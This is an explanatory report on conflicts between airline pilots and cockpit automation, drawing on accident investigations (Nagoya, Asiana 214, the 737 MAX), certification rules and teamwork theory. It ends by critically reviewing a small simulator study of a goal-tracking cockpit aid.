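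## Is it enough for the automation to show its goals and give way to the pilot?

Even well-trained pilots overlook mode changes that the annunciator displays correctly. A manufacturer can respond by making the changes more noticeable and by building an autopilot that gives way when a pilot pushes against it. Neither step requires the automation to identify the crew's goal, because the pilots compare the automation's displayed goal with their own.

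### Available data and observable data

At Nagoya the annunciator showed go-around mode throughout the struggle, so the crew had the data. Woods and Sarter distinguish the presence of data from its observability, which depends on how much mental work a person needs to extract meaning from it. They argue that a display should help pilots notice things they were not looking for or expecting. The annunciator fails this test because it mainly helps a pilot who already suspects the aircraft is in that mode.

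Woods and Sarter doubted that small improvements to the annunciator would help much. They wanted new displays with three properties:

- **Showing transitions.** The display should draw attention to a change, as well as stating the mode that results from it.
- **Showing the future.** It should show what the aircraft ought to do next, and when.
- **Readable as patterns.** A pilot should be able to spot something abnormal at a glance, without reading several codes and combining them.

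Their example of a successful display was the moving map, which draws the planned route as a line ahead of a symbol for the aircraft. A pilot can see from the line where the automation will turn, and can often spot a mistake before the aircraft reaches it.

But the 757 at Cali had a moving map, which could show the course towards Bogotá before a pilot executed it. A good display helps a pilot compare the automation's goal with the crew's more quickly, but the pilot still has to compare them, and this crew was in a hurry. The map had also stopped showing Tulua.

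Vertical navigation is harder to draw. Woods and Sarter call it a four-dimensional problem because a descent involves position over the ground, height and time. A side view can show the planned path and its altitude limits, but whether the aircraft can follow that path also depends on speed, thrust and wind. Different modes also give priority to different targets.

Even a simple side view of the descent might have helped at Strasbourg. The captain could have seen that the line was much too steep, even if he didn't notice that "33" lacked a decimal point.

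### How well pilots notice a better display

*Autoflight Audit* (Rosenkrans, 2008) describes a 1995 simulator experiment in which researchers triggered vertical mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The annunciator showed each change normally, yet 11 of the 12 pilots strayed significantly from their intended path.

Boeing had tried to make such changes easier to notice by briefly drawing a green box around the new mode. Its researchers reported in 2004 that pilots still failed to detect 30–40% of the changes. Pilots might have missed even more without the box, but the result supports Woods and Sarter's doubts about small adjustments.

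Feary and colleagues had better results with a larger redesign, an annunciator that described what the aircraft was doing instead of naming the control mode. They tested it in a 1998 NASA study, *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding*, in which three groups of airline pilots flew a complete simulated flight. Pilots who had first studied the vertical guidance logic performed better than those without that training, and pilots who had both the training and the new display performed best. The display therefore improved on training alone, but no group used it without the training.

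Boeing has also proposed a cockpit with seven modes, with labels such as "CLIMB" and "LEFT TURN". A typical airliner has about 25 modes for thrust, lateral and vertical control, according to Rosenkrans. The proposed design previews the effect of a new target. Pilots would have fewer rules to memorise, but Rosenkrans gives no measurements of how they performed with the design.

Adding warnings is easier than redesigning a display, but it can make matters worse. Woods and Sarter thought that a sound for every trim movement, like the alert the NTSB had wanted after Nagoya, might "say too much". They proposed indications for more specific conditions: automation that is having trouble, automation that is close to the limit of its authority, and two agents competing for a control surface. The last of these happened at Nagoya, and a computer could detect it by comparing the pilot's push with the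 direction of the trim, without any information about the crew's intention to land.

### Searching the mode logic before an aircraft flies

Engineers can look for troublesome mode changes before any pilot encounters them. In model checking, they write the automation's logic as a set of states, with rules for moving from one state to another. They then specify a property the logic should have, such as "the pitch mode changes only after a pilot presses a mode button". A program checks every state the automation can reach under those rules. If it finds a violation, it lists the sequence of events that led to it.

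Computers are useful here because the number of mode combinations grows quickly. An aircraft with 7 thrust modes, 8 lateral modes and 10 vertical modes would have up to 560 combinations, before counting the armed modes or the pilot's possible inputs. Simulator tests could cover only a fraction of the sequences between them. A related method, theorem proving, uses logic to show that a property follows from the rules without checking each state.

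Rosenkrans reports that a team from NASA's Langley Research Center and Rockwell Collins, an avionics manufacturer, applied both methods to a simplified model of a regional jet's flight guidance. The team analyzed only part of the model but found hidden modes, pilot inputs that the system ignored, and unexpected ways of entering and leaving unusual modes.

Not every violation is a fault. The property above would flag an aircraft that levels off at its selected altitude, which pilots expect and want. Engineers have to decide which changes are dangerous, and the program cannot predict whether a tired crew would notice one. It also checks the logic only against properties that somebody has already written down, so it would not catch a pilot entering 8,000 feet instead of 9,000.

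### What the rules require when a pilot overrides the automation

Designers had assumed that a dissatisfied pilot would disconnect the autopilot before moving the controls. The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2004), which proposed new rules and cited the Nagoya accident, notes that pilots had not always done so. The agency chose not to prohibit overrides, because pushing against the autopilot might be a crew's last resort after a failure or when avoiding another aircraft.

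One member of the group that drafted the rule objected to calling an override "normal" because pilots might take it for an ordinary way to disconnect the autopilot. The FAA replied that if it classed an override as abnormal, manufacturers could allow a larger jolt when the autopilot disconnected. The FAA kept the stricter limit on the jolt and added that an override was not the preferred way to disconnect.

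The final rule took effect in May 2006. Its text, in eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, the online edition of American federal regulations, contains four provisions that bear on goal conflicts:

- The autopilot may not create a potential hazard when a pilot applies force against it.
- Pilots must be able to move the thrust levers against the autothrottle without excessive force, and this too may not create a potential hazard.
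- The cockpit must indicate the current mode, including armed modes and any transitions. A switch position does not count as an indication.
- The aircraft must have a means of avoiding speeds outside an acceptable margin around the normal range.

The rule does not require the autopilot to disconnect, and an FAA advisory circular, available through the aviation safety website SKYbrary, describes ways of complying. Under the circular, the autopilot should normally disconnect when a pilot applies a "significant" force, and 25 pounds is acceptable on some aircraft outside the approach. That is less than the 33 pounds in Airbus's modification, but the circular allows higher forces for some approaches, landings and go-arounds. If the pilot pushes too lightly to disconnect the autopilot, the automatic trim should not run so far against the pilot's input that the aircraft moves dangerously when the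 autopilot disconnects.

The circular also recommends an alert if disconnecting the autopilot would leave the pilot with a hard-to-control aircraft. Engineers call this "bark before bite". Such an alert could have warned the Nagoya crew before they disconnected the autopilots.

The Federal Register's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) limits the rule to new designs and some changes to existing ones. It covers the autopilot, autothrottle and flight director but excludes route planning by the flight management computer. The drafters considered including that computer, but doing so went beyond their assignment and could have been too expensive for smaller aircraft. The rule therefore addresses the kind of conflict that happened at Nagoya but not the kind that happened at Cali.

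A second rule covers flight crew error more broadly. Europe adopted it first, through EASA's *ED Decision 2007/010/R* (2007), and the United States followed with the FAA's *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013). The American version, eCFR's *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, requires equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously and to let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. The equipment must also, as far as practicable, help pilots manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make.

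This second rule could cover a wrong entry in the flight management computer. But it leaves much to the judgement of the manufacturer and the regulator, and Cessna complained that its criteria were highly subjective. It also reaches the fleet slowly. The avionics maker Garmin told the FAA that most approval projects were changes to existing aircraft, which often do not have to meet the latest rules.

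### Airbus and Boeing

Pilots often say that Airbus trusts the computer and Boeing trusts the pilot. The comparison applies mainly to fly-by-wire airliners, on which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces electronically. Neither the A300 that crashed at Nagoya nor the 737 MAX is fully fly-by-wire.

On Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft, beginning with the A320, the computers normally enforce hard limits. The aircraft will not bank beyond about 67 degrees or raise its nose into a stall, however far the pilot moves the sidestick. The Boeing 777 has soft limits. Its controls become heavier as the aircraft approaches a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can exceed it.

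Both arrangements have merit. A pilot escaping from terrain in an Airbus can pull the stick fully back at once and let the computer find the steepest safe climb. More precise pitch control might have given the Cali crew extra height. Boeing's arrangement lets the pilot override the computer when it is wrong or when the designers did not foresee the situation. In October 2008, false angle-of-attack data caused a Qantas A330's computers to push the nose down twice in cruise, injuring more than 100 people.

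The manufacturers also differ in what pilots can see and feel. Boeing's control columns are linked, so each pilot can feel what the other is doing, and the thrust levers move when the autothrottle changes the power. Pilots get this information without reading a display. Airbus sidesticks move independently, and the thrust levers stay still while the automation adjusts the engines. The fixed levers are simpler, but pilots have to check the engine instruments to see changes in power.

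Neither philosophy determines how a particular system will behave. The next two cases both involve Boeings. In one, the automation gave way so completely that it stopped protecting the aircraft, and in the other it kept returning after the pilots opposed it.

### San Francisco, 2013

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 291 passengers died. The official account is the NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014).

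The aircraft was too high on a visual approach in good weather. The pilot flying selected flight level change mode, apparently to descend faster. But the crew had set the altitude on the panel to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was already below that, so the automation added power and began to climb.

The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to HOLD mode, in which it leaves the levers where the pilot has put them and does not control the speed. He believed the autothrottle would still keep the aircraft fast enough. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change of mode.

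The crew could have restored speed control without knowing about HOLD. According to NTSB investigators, the autothrottle would have returned to its speed mode if both flight directors had been off at the same time. Asiana's pilots had an informal habit of switching both off and then turning one back on. On this approach, at least one was always on, so the autothrottle never returned to that mode.

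At 500 feet the aircraft was at its proper approach speed of 137 knots, but it was slowing quickly and descending at about 1,200 feet per minute with the engines still at idle. The other pilot called "speed" at 90 feet and 110 knots, and added power too late.

The crew wanted to hold 137 knots, but the automation was not acting to hold any speed. It lacked a speed goal rather than having one that conflicted with the crew's, although the danger was similar. The annunciator showed "HOLD", which a pilot could easily take to mean that the system was holding the speed. A plainer message, such as one stating that nothing was controlling the speed, might have corrected the misunderstanding.

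It is less certain that the crew would have read it. The main display clearly showed the falling airspeed, and they did not react in time. The NTSB listed their inadequate monitoring of airspeed among the probable causes, along with the mismanaged descent, the unintended loss of speed control and the late decision to break off the landing. It also criticised the complexity of the system and how Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training described it.

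Giving way did not help either. The autothrottle did not resist when the pilot moved the levers. According to WGBH's *NTSB too much technology too little training caused Asiana crash* (2014), Asiana argued that the system should have continued to maintain speed in HOLD mode.

The 777's autothrottle could engage by itself when the speed fell too low, but not in HOLD mode. The NTSB found that, had it done so in HOLD, it would probably have added power about 20 seconds before impact, which might have prevented the crash. Such a safeguard needs only a minimum speed and does not have to estimate what the pilot is thinking.

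The 2006 rule's drafters considered requiring automatic engagement at low speed but decided against it. The FAA explained that many aircraft had no autothrottle and that a system that engaged at the wrong moment, such as on the ground, could be dangerous. Manufacturers could comply by providing a suitable alert instead, and the 777 predated the rule anyway.

### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

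Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were new 737 MAX 8s, and a false sensor reading activated the same software on both.

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the MAX because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled near a stall. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the wings met the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the stabilizer to push the nose down. It relied on one of the two angle-of-attack sensors, although the other was available for comparison.

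Each MCAS activation could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees in about nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt the movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS started again five seconds after the pilot released the switches.

Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee described the result in its 2019 report on the Lion Air crash. The left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and for several minutes the captain trimmed it back up. He then handed control to the first officer. The first officer's corrections were too short to counter MCAS, and the aircraft dived.

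A different crew had encountered the same fault in the same aircraft the previous day. With a third pilot's help, they switched off the electric trim and flew on to Jakarta. The fault was therefore survivable, but the outcome depended on whether the crew recognised it.

The sensor had failed, but the software responded to the faulty reading as Boeing had designed it to. These accidents combined an equipment failure with a goal conflict. The pilots were trying to climb or hold their height, while MCAS was acting to reduce an angle that was not too steep.

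Neither crew had a display that explained this. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. The trim wheels turned beside the pilots' knees, but on a 737 they also turn during ordinary manual flight. An alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAXs, because Boeing's software had linked it to an optional instrument.

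The false reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The NTSB noted in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of an unwanted MCAS activation had not reproduced these alerts. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within seconds. The FAA's 2004 proposal had used similar figures for autopilot disconnections: less than a second to recognise an upset, then three seconds to react in cruise.

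MCAS was also poor at giving way to the pilot. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the automatic trim from pushing the nose down. Boeing disabled this protection for MCAS because the system had to work while a pilot was pulling towards a stall. A rule that automation must always yield to the column would have defeated the purpose of MCAS. But Boeing could have made it stop after the pilot had trimmed against it, or limited how far it could move the stabilizer in total to what a pilot could counter with the column.

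Disconnecting the system was not always enough. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS from Boeing's bulletin after the first crash, and they switched off the electric trim. By then the stabilizer was well out of position and the aircraft was flying very fast, so air loads made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. The crew switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The NTSB and French investigators thought the Ethiopian report of 2022 gave too little weight to the crew's actions, including leaving the engines near takeoff power.

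Showing the automation's goals more clearly would have improved both crews' chances, but it is uncertain by how much, given the number of alerts they already faced. A system that compared its sensors and gave way after the pilots' first opposing input would very probably have prevented both crashes, without needing a model of the pilots' goals.

### Rules since the MAX

The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, on conditions that addressed most of these faults. The revised software compares both sensors and shuts MCAS off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it cannot move the stabilizer further than a pilot can counter by pulling on the column. The sensor disagreement message now works on every MAX, and pilots must train for these failures in a simulator.

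In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it might fail. Starting two years later, the Act also barred the FAA from approving new airliners without a modern crew-alerting system. Congress later exempted two more MAX versions that would have missed the deadline, but required additional angle-of-attack safeguards across the MAX fleet.

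The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) also changed how manufacturers must analyse failures on large aircraft, including failures of flight controls, by standardising the criteria. In Europe, EASA has consulted on changes to its rule on flight crew error and the accompanying guidance.

In mid-2026, eCFR still showed the American flight guidance rule, which covers overrides, as adopted in 2006 and the crew error rule as adopted in 2013. Neither would necessarily have caught MCAS. The override provision concerns the autopilot, which was off when MCAS operated, and Boeing applied for approval of the MAX in 2012, before the crew error rule existed.

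Neither rule requires the automation to compare its targets with what the crew has agreed to do. A new airliner could display its selected altitude clearly, disconnect its autopilot when a pilot pushes firmly on the controls, and still descend to 8,000 feet after a controller had cleared it to 9,000.

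## What would it take for a crew and its automation to share a goal?

To compare its targets with what a crew has agreed to do, the automation would need a record of that agreement, separate from the numbers the crew has entered. Billings included a similar principle in his 1991 guidelines for NASA: "Each element of the system must have knowledge of the others' intent."

### Why the principle runs both ways

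Pilots and automation cannot check each other for mistakes unless each has information about the other's goal, and sometimes the reason for it. An aircraft descending through 9,000 feet may be where it should be or on its way to a collision, depending on its clearance. Inaction is even harder to judge, because a machine cannot distinguish a pilot who has decided to wait from one who has forgotten to act.

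Billings applied the principle to air traffic control as well. Pilots file a flight plan to tell controllers what they intend to do, and controllers reply with a clearance. The MITRE Corporation had described a future system in which aircraft would send their intentions to the ground, but its document did not mention the ground sending its intentions to aircraft, which Billings insisted was also necessary.

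He thought these exchanges were least reliable in abnormal situations. In one study of incident reports that he cited, handling an in-flight emergency led to another problem in about a third of cases, most often involving other aircraft. He thought better communication of intent would probably have prevented some of these problems, though the reports could not prove it.

But a crew can know what its automation is set to do and still be in conflict with it. The captain at Nagoya read the go-around mode aloud twice but kept trying to land. Researchers in artificial intelligence and psychology have tried to define what else partners need to act together.

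### Two drivers in a convoy

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, use the example of one driver leading another until the second recognises the way home. Even if each driver intends to do their part and knows that the other does too, the arrangement can fail. If the leader turns into a side street, the follower may conclude that the leader is lost and drive off. If the follower stops with engine trouble, the leader may assume that the follower now knows the way and carry on alone.

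The drivers also need an obligation to keep each other informed. In simplified form, the theory says that two partners are jointly committed to a goal if they meet these conditions:

1. Both believe that they have not reached the goal yet, and both want to reach it. Each believes this about the other, believes that the other believes it, and so on. The theory calls this mutual belief.
2. Each keeps pursuing the goal until it turns out to be achieved or impossible, or the reason for it no longer applies.
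3. A partner who privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible may stop pursuing it, but must then make the discovery known to the other.

In one version, from course slides by the computer scientist Peter Stone, partners must also tell each other when a goal has become irrelevant. This matters in flying because a controller can cancel an instruction at any time.

The follower can keep going after a puzzling turn because the leader has a duty to report if something is wrong. In *Teamwork*, Cohen and Levesque (1991) describe partners as accepting some extra work in exchange for protection against certain failures and misunderstandings.

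Mutual belief is a demanding condition because it involves an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. *Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2023) showed that people can act jointly without it, and proposed a weaker condition that ties each partner's belief to the time when that partner acts. A pilot may therefore only need to learn of a change before taking the next action that depends on it.

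### Applying the conditions to a silent mode change

Suppose a controller has told a crew to cross a waypoint at 10,000 feet, and the automation is flying a programmed descent that will meet the restriction. A tailwind pushes the speed too far above its target. The automation stops following the path in order to control the speed, and the only sign is that the annunciator changes from "VNAV PTH" to "VNAV SPD".

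Before the change, the crew and the automation are both acting to reach 10,000 feet at the waypoint. The pilots can look up the restriction in the flight management computer, but the computer's only information about what they want is what somebody typed, so the first condition is only partly met.

The automation arguably meets the second condition, even though it gives up the path. With the engines at idle, it cannot hold both the path and the speed, so the goal has become impossible for it to reach on its own. The pilots might still reach it by extending the speedbrakes, which is a good reason to alert them.

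The third condition fails. The code on the display has changed, but the automation receives no signal that either pilot has read it. The new code also only names a mode, and the pilots need a warning that they will probably miss the restriction. They keep relying on the automation to meet it, although the automation is no longer guiding the aircraft to do so.

On this analysis, the fault lies in failing to tell the crew about the mode change, and the change itself may be justified. This distinction is useful to designers because some automatic changes protect the aircraft, and banning them all would be dangerous. The analysis also suggests which changes need more than a new code on the display. Pilots do not expect the automation to abandon a restriction they still want to meet, so it would be reasonable to require a pilot to acknowledge that change.

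The crew has the same duty. The pilots in Sarter and Woods's survey who left an outdated cruise altitude in the computer had dropped a goal without telling the machine. The duty also applies between pilots. The first officer at Nagoya did not meet it when he did not say that he could not disengage go-around mode.

### Plans with gaps in them

Crews often have to act before their plan is complete. For example, they may start a descent without knowing which runway they will use. In *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action*, Grosz and Kraus (1996) developed a theory of how partners can work together from a partly specified plan.

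In their main example, Kate and Dan cook dinner. Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make the dessert together. Neither needs to know every detail of the other's dish, and Kate can settle on mushroom puffs before she has found a recipe. But they must both know how they will make the dessert, and they must not need the same pan at the same time.

A crew and its automation can divide their work in a similar way. The pilots do not need to know every small movement of the elevators, and the autopilot can work without their reasons for preferring one runway. But the crew and the automation do need to agree on anything they both control, such as the aircraft's pitch at Nagoya.

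Grosz and Kraus argue that designers cannot add the ability to collaborate to a system afterwards. This would be a problem for airlines, which keep their aircraft for decades. But Grosz and Kraus were aiming for a fully collaborative computer, and a device that only compares two altitudes should be much easier to add.

### Common ground

When part of a plan changes, the partners also have to know which parts still apply. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) describes a simulator study by Sarter and Woods in which pilots had programmed an approach to runway 24 left with several altitude restrictions. The controller then moved them to the parallel runway, 24 right. When the pilots entered the new runway into the computer, it deleted all the restrictions, although they still applied. The only sign of the deletion was that two indications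 disappeared from the displays.

Of the 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what had happened, 12 noticed but could not recover before the aircraft broke a restriction, and only two caught the problem in time.

A human colleague would probably have kept the restrictions, because both pilots would have known that the change of runway did not affect them. Klein and colleagues call such shared knowledge, beliefs and assumptions common ground, which lets people coordinate with very short messages. Partners also have to be able to predict each other's actions and redirect each other when conditions change. All this depends on what the researchers call a "Basic Compact", a usually unspoken agreement to keep coordinating, repair misunderstandings and give notice before dropping out.

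People lose common ground too. In another simulated flight, a captain was trying to find out whether fuel was leaking from one wing or the gauge was faulty. A leak would have made that wing lighter, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer said no. The aircraft was handling badly, but he was managing to keep it level and thought the others already knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that the leak was real.

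Klein and colleagues therefore treat common ground as something partners have to keep repairing. They describe a typical breakdown in which one person assumes that another knows something. The other person doesn't know to ask about it, and the silence seems to confirm the assumption. Similarly, the pilots in the runway study assumed that the computer had kept the restrictions, and it gave them no clear sign that it hadn't.

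### Four levels of sharing

These theories show that "sharing a goal" can mean several things. The table lists four of them, using the example of a crew cleared to descend to 9,000 feet because another aircraft is at 8,000. A machine "knows" something only in the sense that it stores the information in a form it can use.

| Level | In the example | Does an ordinary autopilot reach it? |
|---|---|---|
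| Having the same target value | The crew wants 9,000 feet and the autopilot is descending to 9,000 | Yes, if the pilot enters the right number and engages a suitable mode |
| Knowing each other's target | The pilots can read the autopilot's target, and the autopilot has its own record of theirs | Only on the pilots' side |
| Knowing the purpose | Both know about the aircraft at 8,000 feet | No |
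| Being committed to repairing disagreement | Whichever side finds a mismatch raises it and keeps doing so until they have resolved it | No |

An ordinary autopilot has the same target as the crew when everything goes well. After a wrong entry, as in Funk's example, the two do not share even a target. An autopilot that disconnects when a pilot pushes against it does not reach the level of repair either, because it stops opposing the pilot but may leave the disagreement unexplained.

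Designers do not have to build these levels in order. A device with a separate record of the clearance could alert the crew to the wrong altitude without any information about the other aircraft.

The purpose matters when circumstances change and somebody has to decide whether the old target still makes sense, as happened after the runway change. It is also harder to give the automation a purpose than a target, because pilots enter an altitude but not their reason for wanting it.

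### Is automation a member of the team?

Some researchers at NASA think automation has become capable enough to be treated as a colleague. In *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, Shively, Lachter and colleagues propose extending airline crews' teamwork training to machines. Pilots and automation would communicate in both directions and have "working agreements" about who does what in which conditions. If the pilot's actions seemed inconsistent with the plan, the automation could call for a new briefing to check that they still had the same goals.

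*Human Automation Teaming* describes a prototype with some of these features, which 12 airline pilots used in a simulator to choose a diversion airport. They reported that it made the decision easier and reduced their workload. This is encouraging, but it is the pilots' own opinion, and choosing an airport with automation is very different from resolving a struggle with it over the controls.

Others object to the word "team". Klein and colleagues cite William Clancey, who argued that true collaboration requires the kind of consciousness that lets someone have a personal project, not just a task. On this view, a machine cannot commit itself to anything because it has nothing of its own at stake. Clancey preferred to call such a program an assistant.

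In *Enough Fluff*, Kaliardos (2022), writing from within the FAA, makes the more practical objection that engineers cannot work out what to build, or regulators what to test, from phrases such as "mutual trust" and "shared understanding." The FAA does not accept even "situation awareness" as a sufficient description of what a display is for. The manufacturer of a traffic display has to explain how pilots will use it, for example to help them spot another aircraft through the window.

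The word could also mislead people about responsibility. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, point out that the rules for approving aircraft treat the aircraft as a tool of the pilots, who are responsible for operating it safely. If a machine has the authority to act but a person is responsible for the result, that person has the added work of monitoring the machine. According to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace*, FAA rules hold the pilot in command responsible no matter how much automation is in use. A pilot who thinks of the automation as a teammate might expect it to share that responsibility, or to speak up as a good first officer would.

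These are good reasons to be careful with the word, but designers can use the conditions for joint action without it. Klein and colleagues accept that no existing or foreseeable automation could fully take part in a Basic Compact, but they keep the language of teamwork because it may help designers prevent surprises. Billings went further, calling automation a tool while still wanting it to have information about the pilots' intent.

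For example, the duty to report an abandoned goal could become this requirement: "If the automation stops pursuing an altitude restriction that the crew has entered, it must identify the restriction and display the message until a pilot acknowledges it." An engineer can test that without deciding whether a machine can commit to a goal. Kaliardos recommends specific, objective descriptions of this kind. Programmers have already written similar rules for groups of software agents, requiring a program that can no longer do its part to notify the others.

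Such messages interrupt people. Klein and colleagues mention accidents in which controllers asked pilots for information during a checklist and the pilots then missed critical steps. Designers would have to limit acknowledgements to the changes that matter and choose when to ask for them.

Requirements also cannot replace a colleague who cares how the flight ends, because they cover only the situations that someone anticipated. A first officer who wants to arrive safely can object to a danger that no designer foresaw.

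## Did it help when a cockpit aid was told the crew's goals?

In the mid-1990s, Funk's group at Oregon State University built the AgendaManager, a cockpit aid that kept its own record of what the crew had agreed to do. NASA's Ames Research Center paid for it. The group cited the Nagoya and Cali accidents as examples of the conflicts it should catch. In a simulator, eight airline pilots corrected all of the planned goal conflicts with the aid and 70% with a conventional alerting display. The result is promising, but the experiment was too small and too simple to show how much the aid would help on a real flight.

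### What ordinary alerts missed

Airliners already had central displays for warnings. Boeing's was the Engine Indication and Crew Alerting System (EICAS), which shows, for example, an engine fire in red and a loss of hydraulic pressure in amber. Funk explains that such systems monitored the equipment but not what the pilots were trying to do. They would warn a crew that exceeded the aircraft's maximum speed, but not one that exceeded 240 knots after a controller had told them to hold that speed. They also could not detect an autopilot set to 8,000 feet instead of 9,000, because flying at 8,000 feet is not abnormal.

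The group's earlier aid, the Cockpit Task Management System, reminded pilots of their tasks and ranked them. Funk, Cha and colleagues (1999), in *Agenda Management*, report that 12 people tested it in a simulator. With the aid, they gave tasks the wrong priority 41% less often and left 82% fewer tasks incomplete. But the system tracked only the pilots' tasks, so it could not detect a conflict with the autopilot.

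The AgendaManager also covered the machines' goals. It only displayed messages and left every action to the pilot, because Funk and Braune wanted to keep the pilot in control and avoid the extra work of a complicated exchange with the computer.

### From a readback to an alert

Pilots repeat a controller's instructions over the radio so that the controller can correct any mistake. These readbacks gave the program a record of the crew's goals without requiring the pilots to type or say anything extra. The program consisted of small modules, called agents, each of which represented a pilot, a machine, a goal or some other part of the flight. With Funk's example of the wrong altitude, it worked like this:

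1. A controller clears the aircraft to descend from 12,000 feet to 9,000, and the pilot reads this back. A speech recogniser connected to the pilot's microphone converts the words into a code.
2. The Flightcrew Agent interprets the code as a goal of the pilot and creates a Goal Agent for "descend to 9,000 ft".
3. The pilot sets 8,000 feet on the panel by mistake. The Autoflight Agent reads the autopilot's mode and target, and creates another Goal Agent for "descend to 8,000 ft".
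4. The Agenda Agent, which keeps the list of all current goals, has the new goal checked against the others. The two altitudes are incompatible.
5. An amber message on the display tells the pilot about the conflict.
6. The pilot resets the panel to 9,000 feet, and the two goals agree again.

Each goal also had a Function Agent, which monitored progress towards it. In this example, that agent would detect no problem until the aircraft reached 9,000 feet, so only comparing the two goals can reveal the error earlier. At 1,500 feet per minute, the alert can appear two minutes before the aircraft reaches that altitude.

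The display ranked its messages by importance and urgency, whereas existing systems listed faults of the same category in the order they occurred. Funk and Braune illustrate the ranking with an unlikely situation in which the aircraft is at the wrong altitude and has several faults at once. A fire in the left engine is at the top, in red. Next are the goals for controlling the flight path, with amber messages for the altitude conflict and for a speed that is too high and not falling. The heading is already correct, so its message is an unobtrusive gray. Low hydraulic pressure is further down, also in amber. A fuel imbalance that the pilot is already correcting is last, in white.

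The program treated the readback as what the crew wanted, which is usually reasonable, but it did not determine which altitude was right. If a pilot misheard 9,000 as 8,000, read back 8,000 and set 8,000, the program would detect no mismatch, and only the controller could catch the error. The program would also miss a change of plan that the pilot did not say aloud.

The Oregon State University group's functional model of the process called for inferring goals that other actors had not declared. The group tried this but left it out of the version that airline pilots tested, so the experiment measured the value of goals that pilots had stated.

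The aid depended on accurate speech recognition. In a separate trial that Funk reports, private pilots hand-flew a simulated trip from Eugene to Portland, Oregon, while the program registered their spoken goals. The researchers estimated that it recognised at least 87% of the goals at the first attempt and 99% after pilots repeated those it had failed to recognise. They considered the first figure too low for real aircraft. Using the system did not measurably increase the pilots' workload or impair their flying, although a trial with data from eight people could easily have missed a small effect.

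### Ten pilots and two flights

Ten airline pilots took part in the main experiment. The researchers used the first two to refine the scenarios and fix software problems, and analysed the results of the other eight.

Each pilot spent 40 minutes training the recogniser to his or her voice, then learned to fly the simulator, read both displays, and recognise and correct the kinds of faults and goal conflicts the experimenters would introduce. After lunch, the pilot flew two 30-minute flights, one with the AgendaManager and one with the laboratory's own model of EICAS. The researchers balanced the order of the displays and scenarios so that practice would not consistently favour one display.

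The last column of the table gives the p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the choice of display had no effect. Researchers commonly call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | AgendaManager | EICAS | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conflicts corrected | 100% | 70% | 0.057 |
| Average time to resolve a conflict | 34.7 s | 53.6 s | 0.082 |
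| Correct priority between flying and managing equipment | 72% | 46% | 0.031 |
| Average number of functions going badly at any time | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.047 |
| Time with all functions satisfactory | 65% | 52% | 0.025 |
| Time to correct an equipment fault | 19.5 s | 19.6 s | 0.981 |
| Time to set up the autopilot | 7.0 s | 5.9 s | 0.140 |
| Pilots' rating, from −5 to +5 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 0.0006 |

Both displays gave the same help with correcting equipment faults, and the pilots did about equally well with either. They also ranked equipment faults against one another correctly every time. The researchers took this as a sign that they had not accidentally favoured their own system. This was a sensible check, but with eight pilots it could only have revealed a large bias.

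### How strong the evidence is

Neither of the two measures that bear directly on goal conflicts was significant at the 0.05 level. In their 1997 conference paper, Funk and colleagues nevertheless wrote that "the results clearly indicate" success on these measures. Funk and Braune were more careful in 1999 and called the results "suggestive evidence". But in the next sentence they described the difference between 100% and 70% as significant at the 0.05 level, which contradicts the p-value of 0.0572 in their table.

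A p-value of 0.057 is not much weaker evidence than 0.049, and an experiment with only eight pilots can easily miss the 0.05 threshold even when the effect is real. The bigger problem is that eight pilots are too few to show how large the effect is. Funk and Braune also do not report how many conflicts each pilot faced, so it is unclear how many missed conflicts the 30% represents.

The results that did pass the significance threshold are weaker than they look. The researchers ran eight tests, and each extra test makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance. A strict correction would lower the threshold to about 0.006, which only the pilots' rating would meet. The pilots knew which display was new, though, and may have rated it well out of kindness to the people who built it.

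The AgendaManager also recorded the data for every measure except the rating. Its Function Agents classified each function as satisfactory or not, and pilots who flew with the aid could see those classifications on the display and respond to them. They would probably have scored better on "time with all functions satisfactory" even if they were not flying more safely. The count of goal conflicts is less open to this objection, because checking whether two altitudes match takes no judgement.

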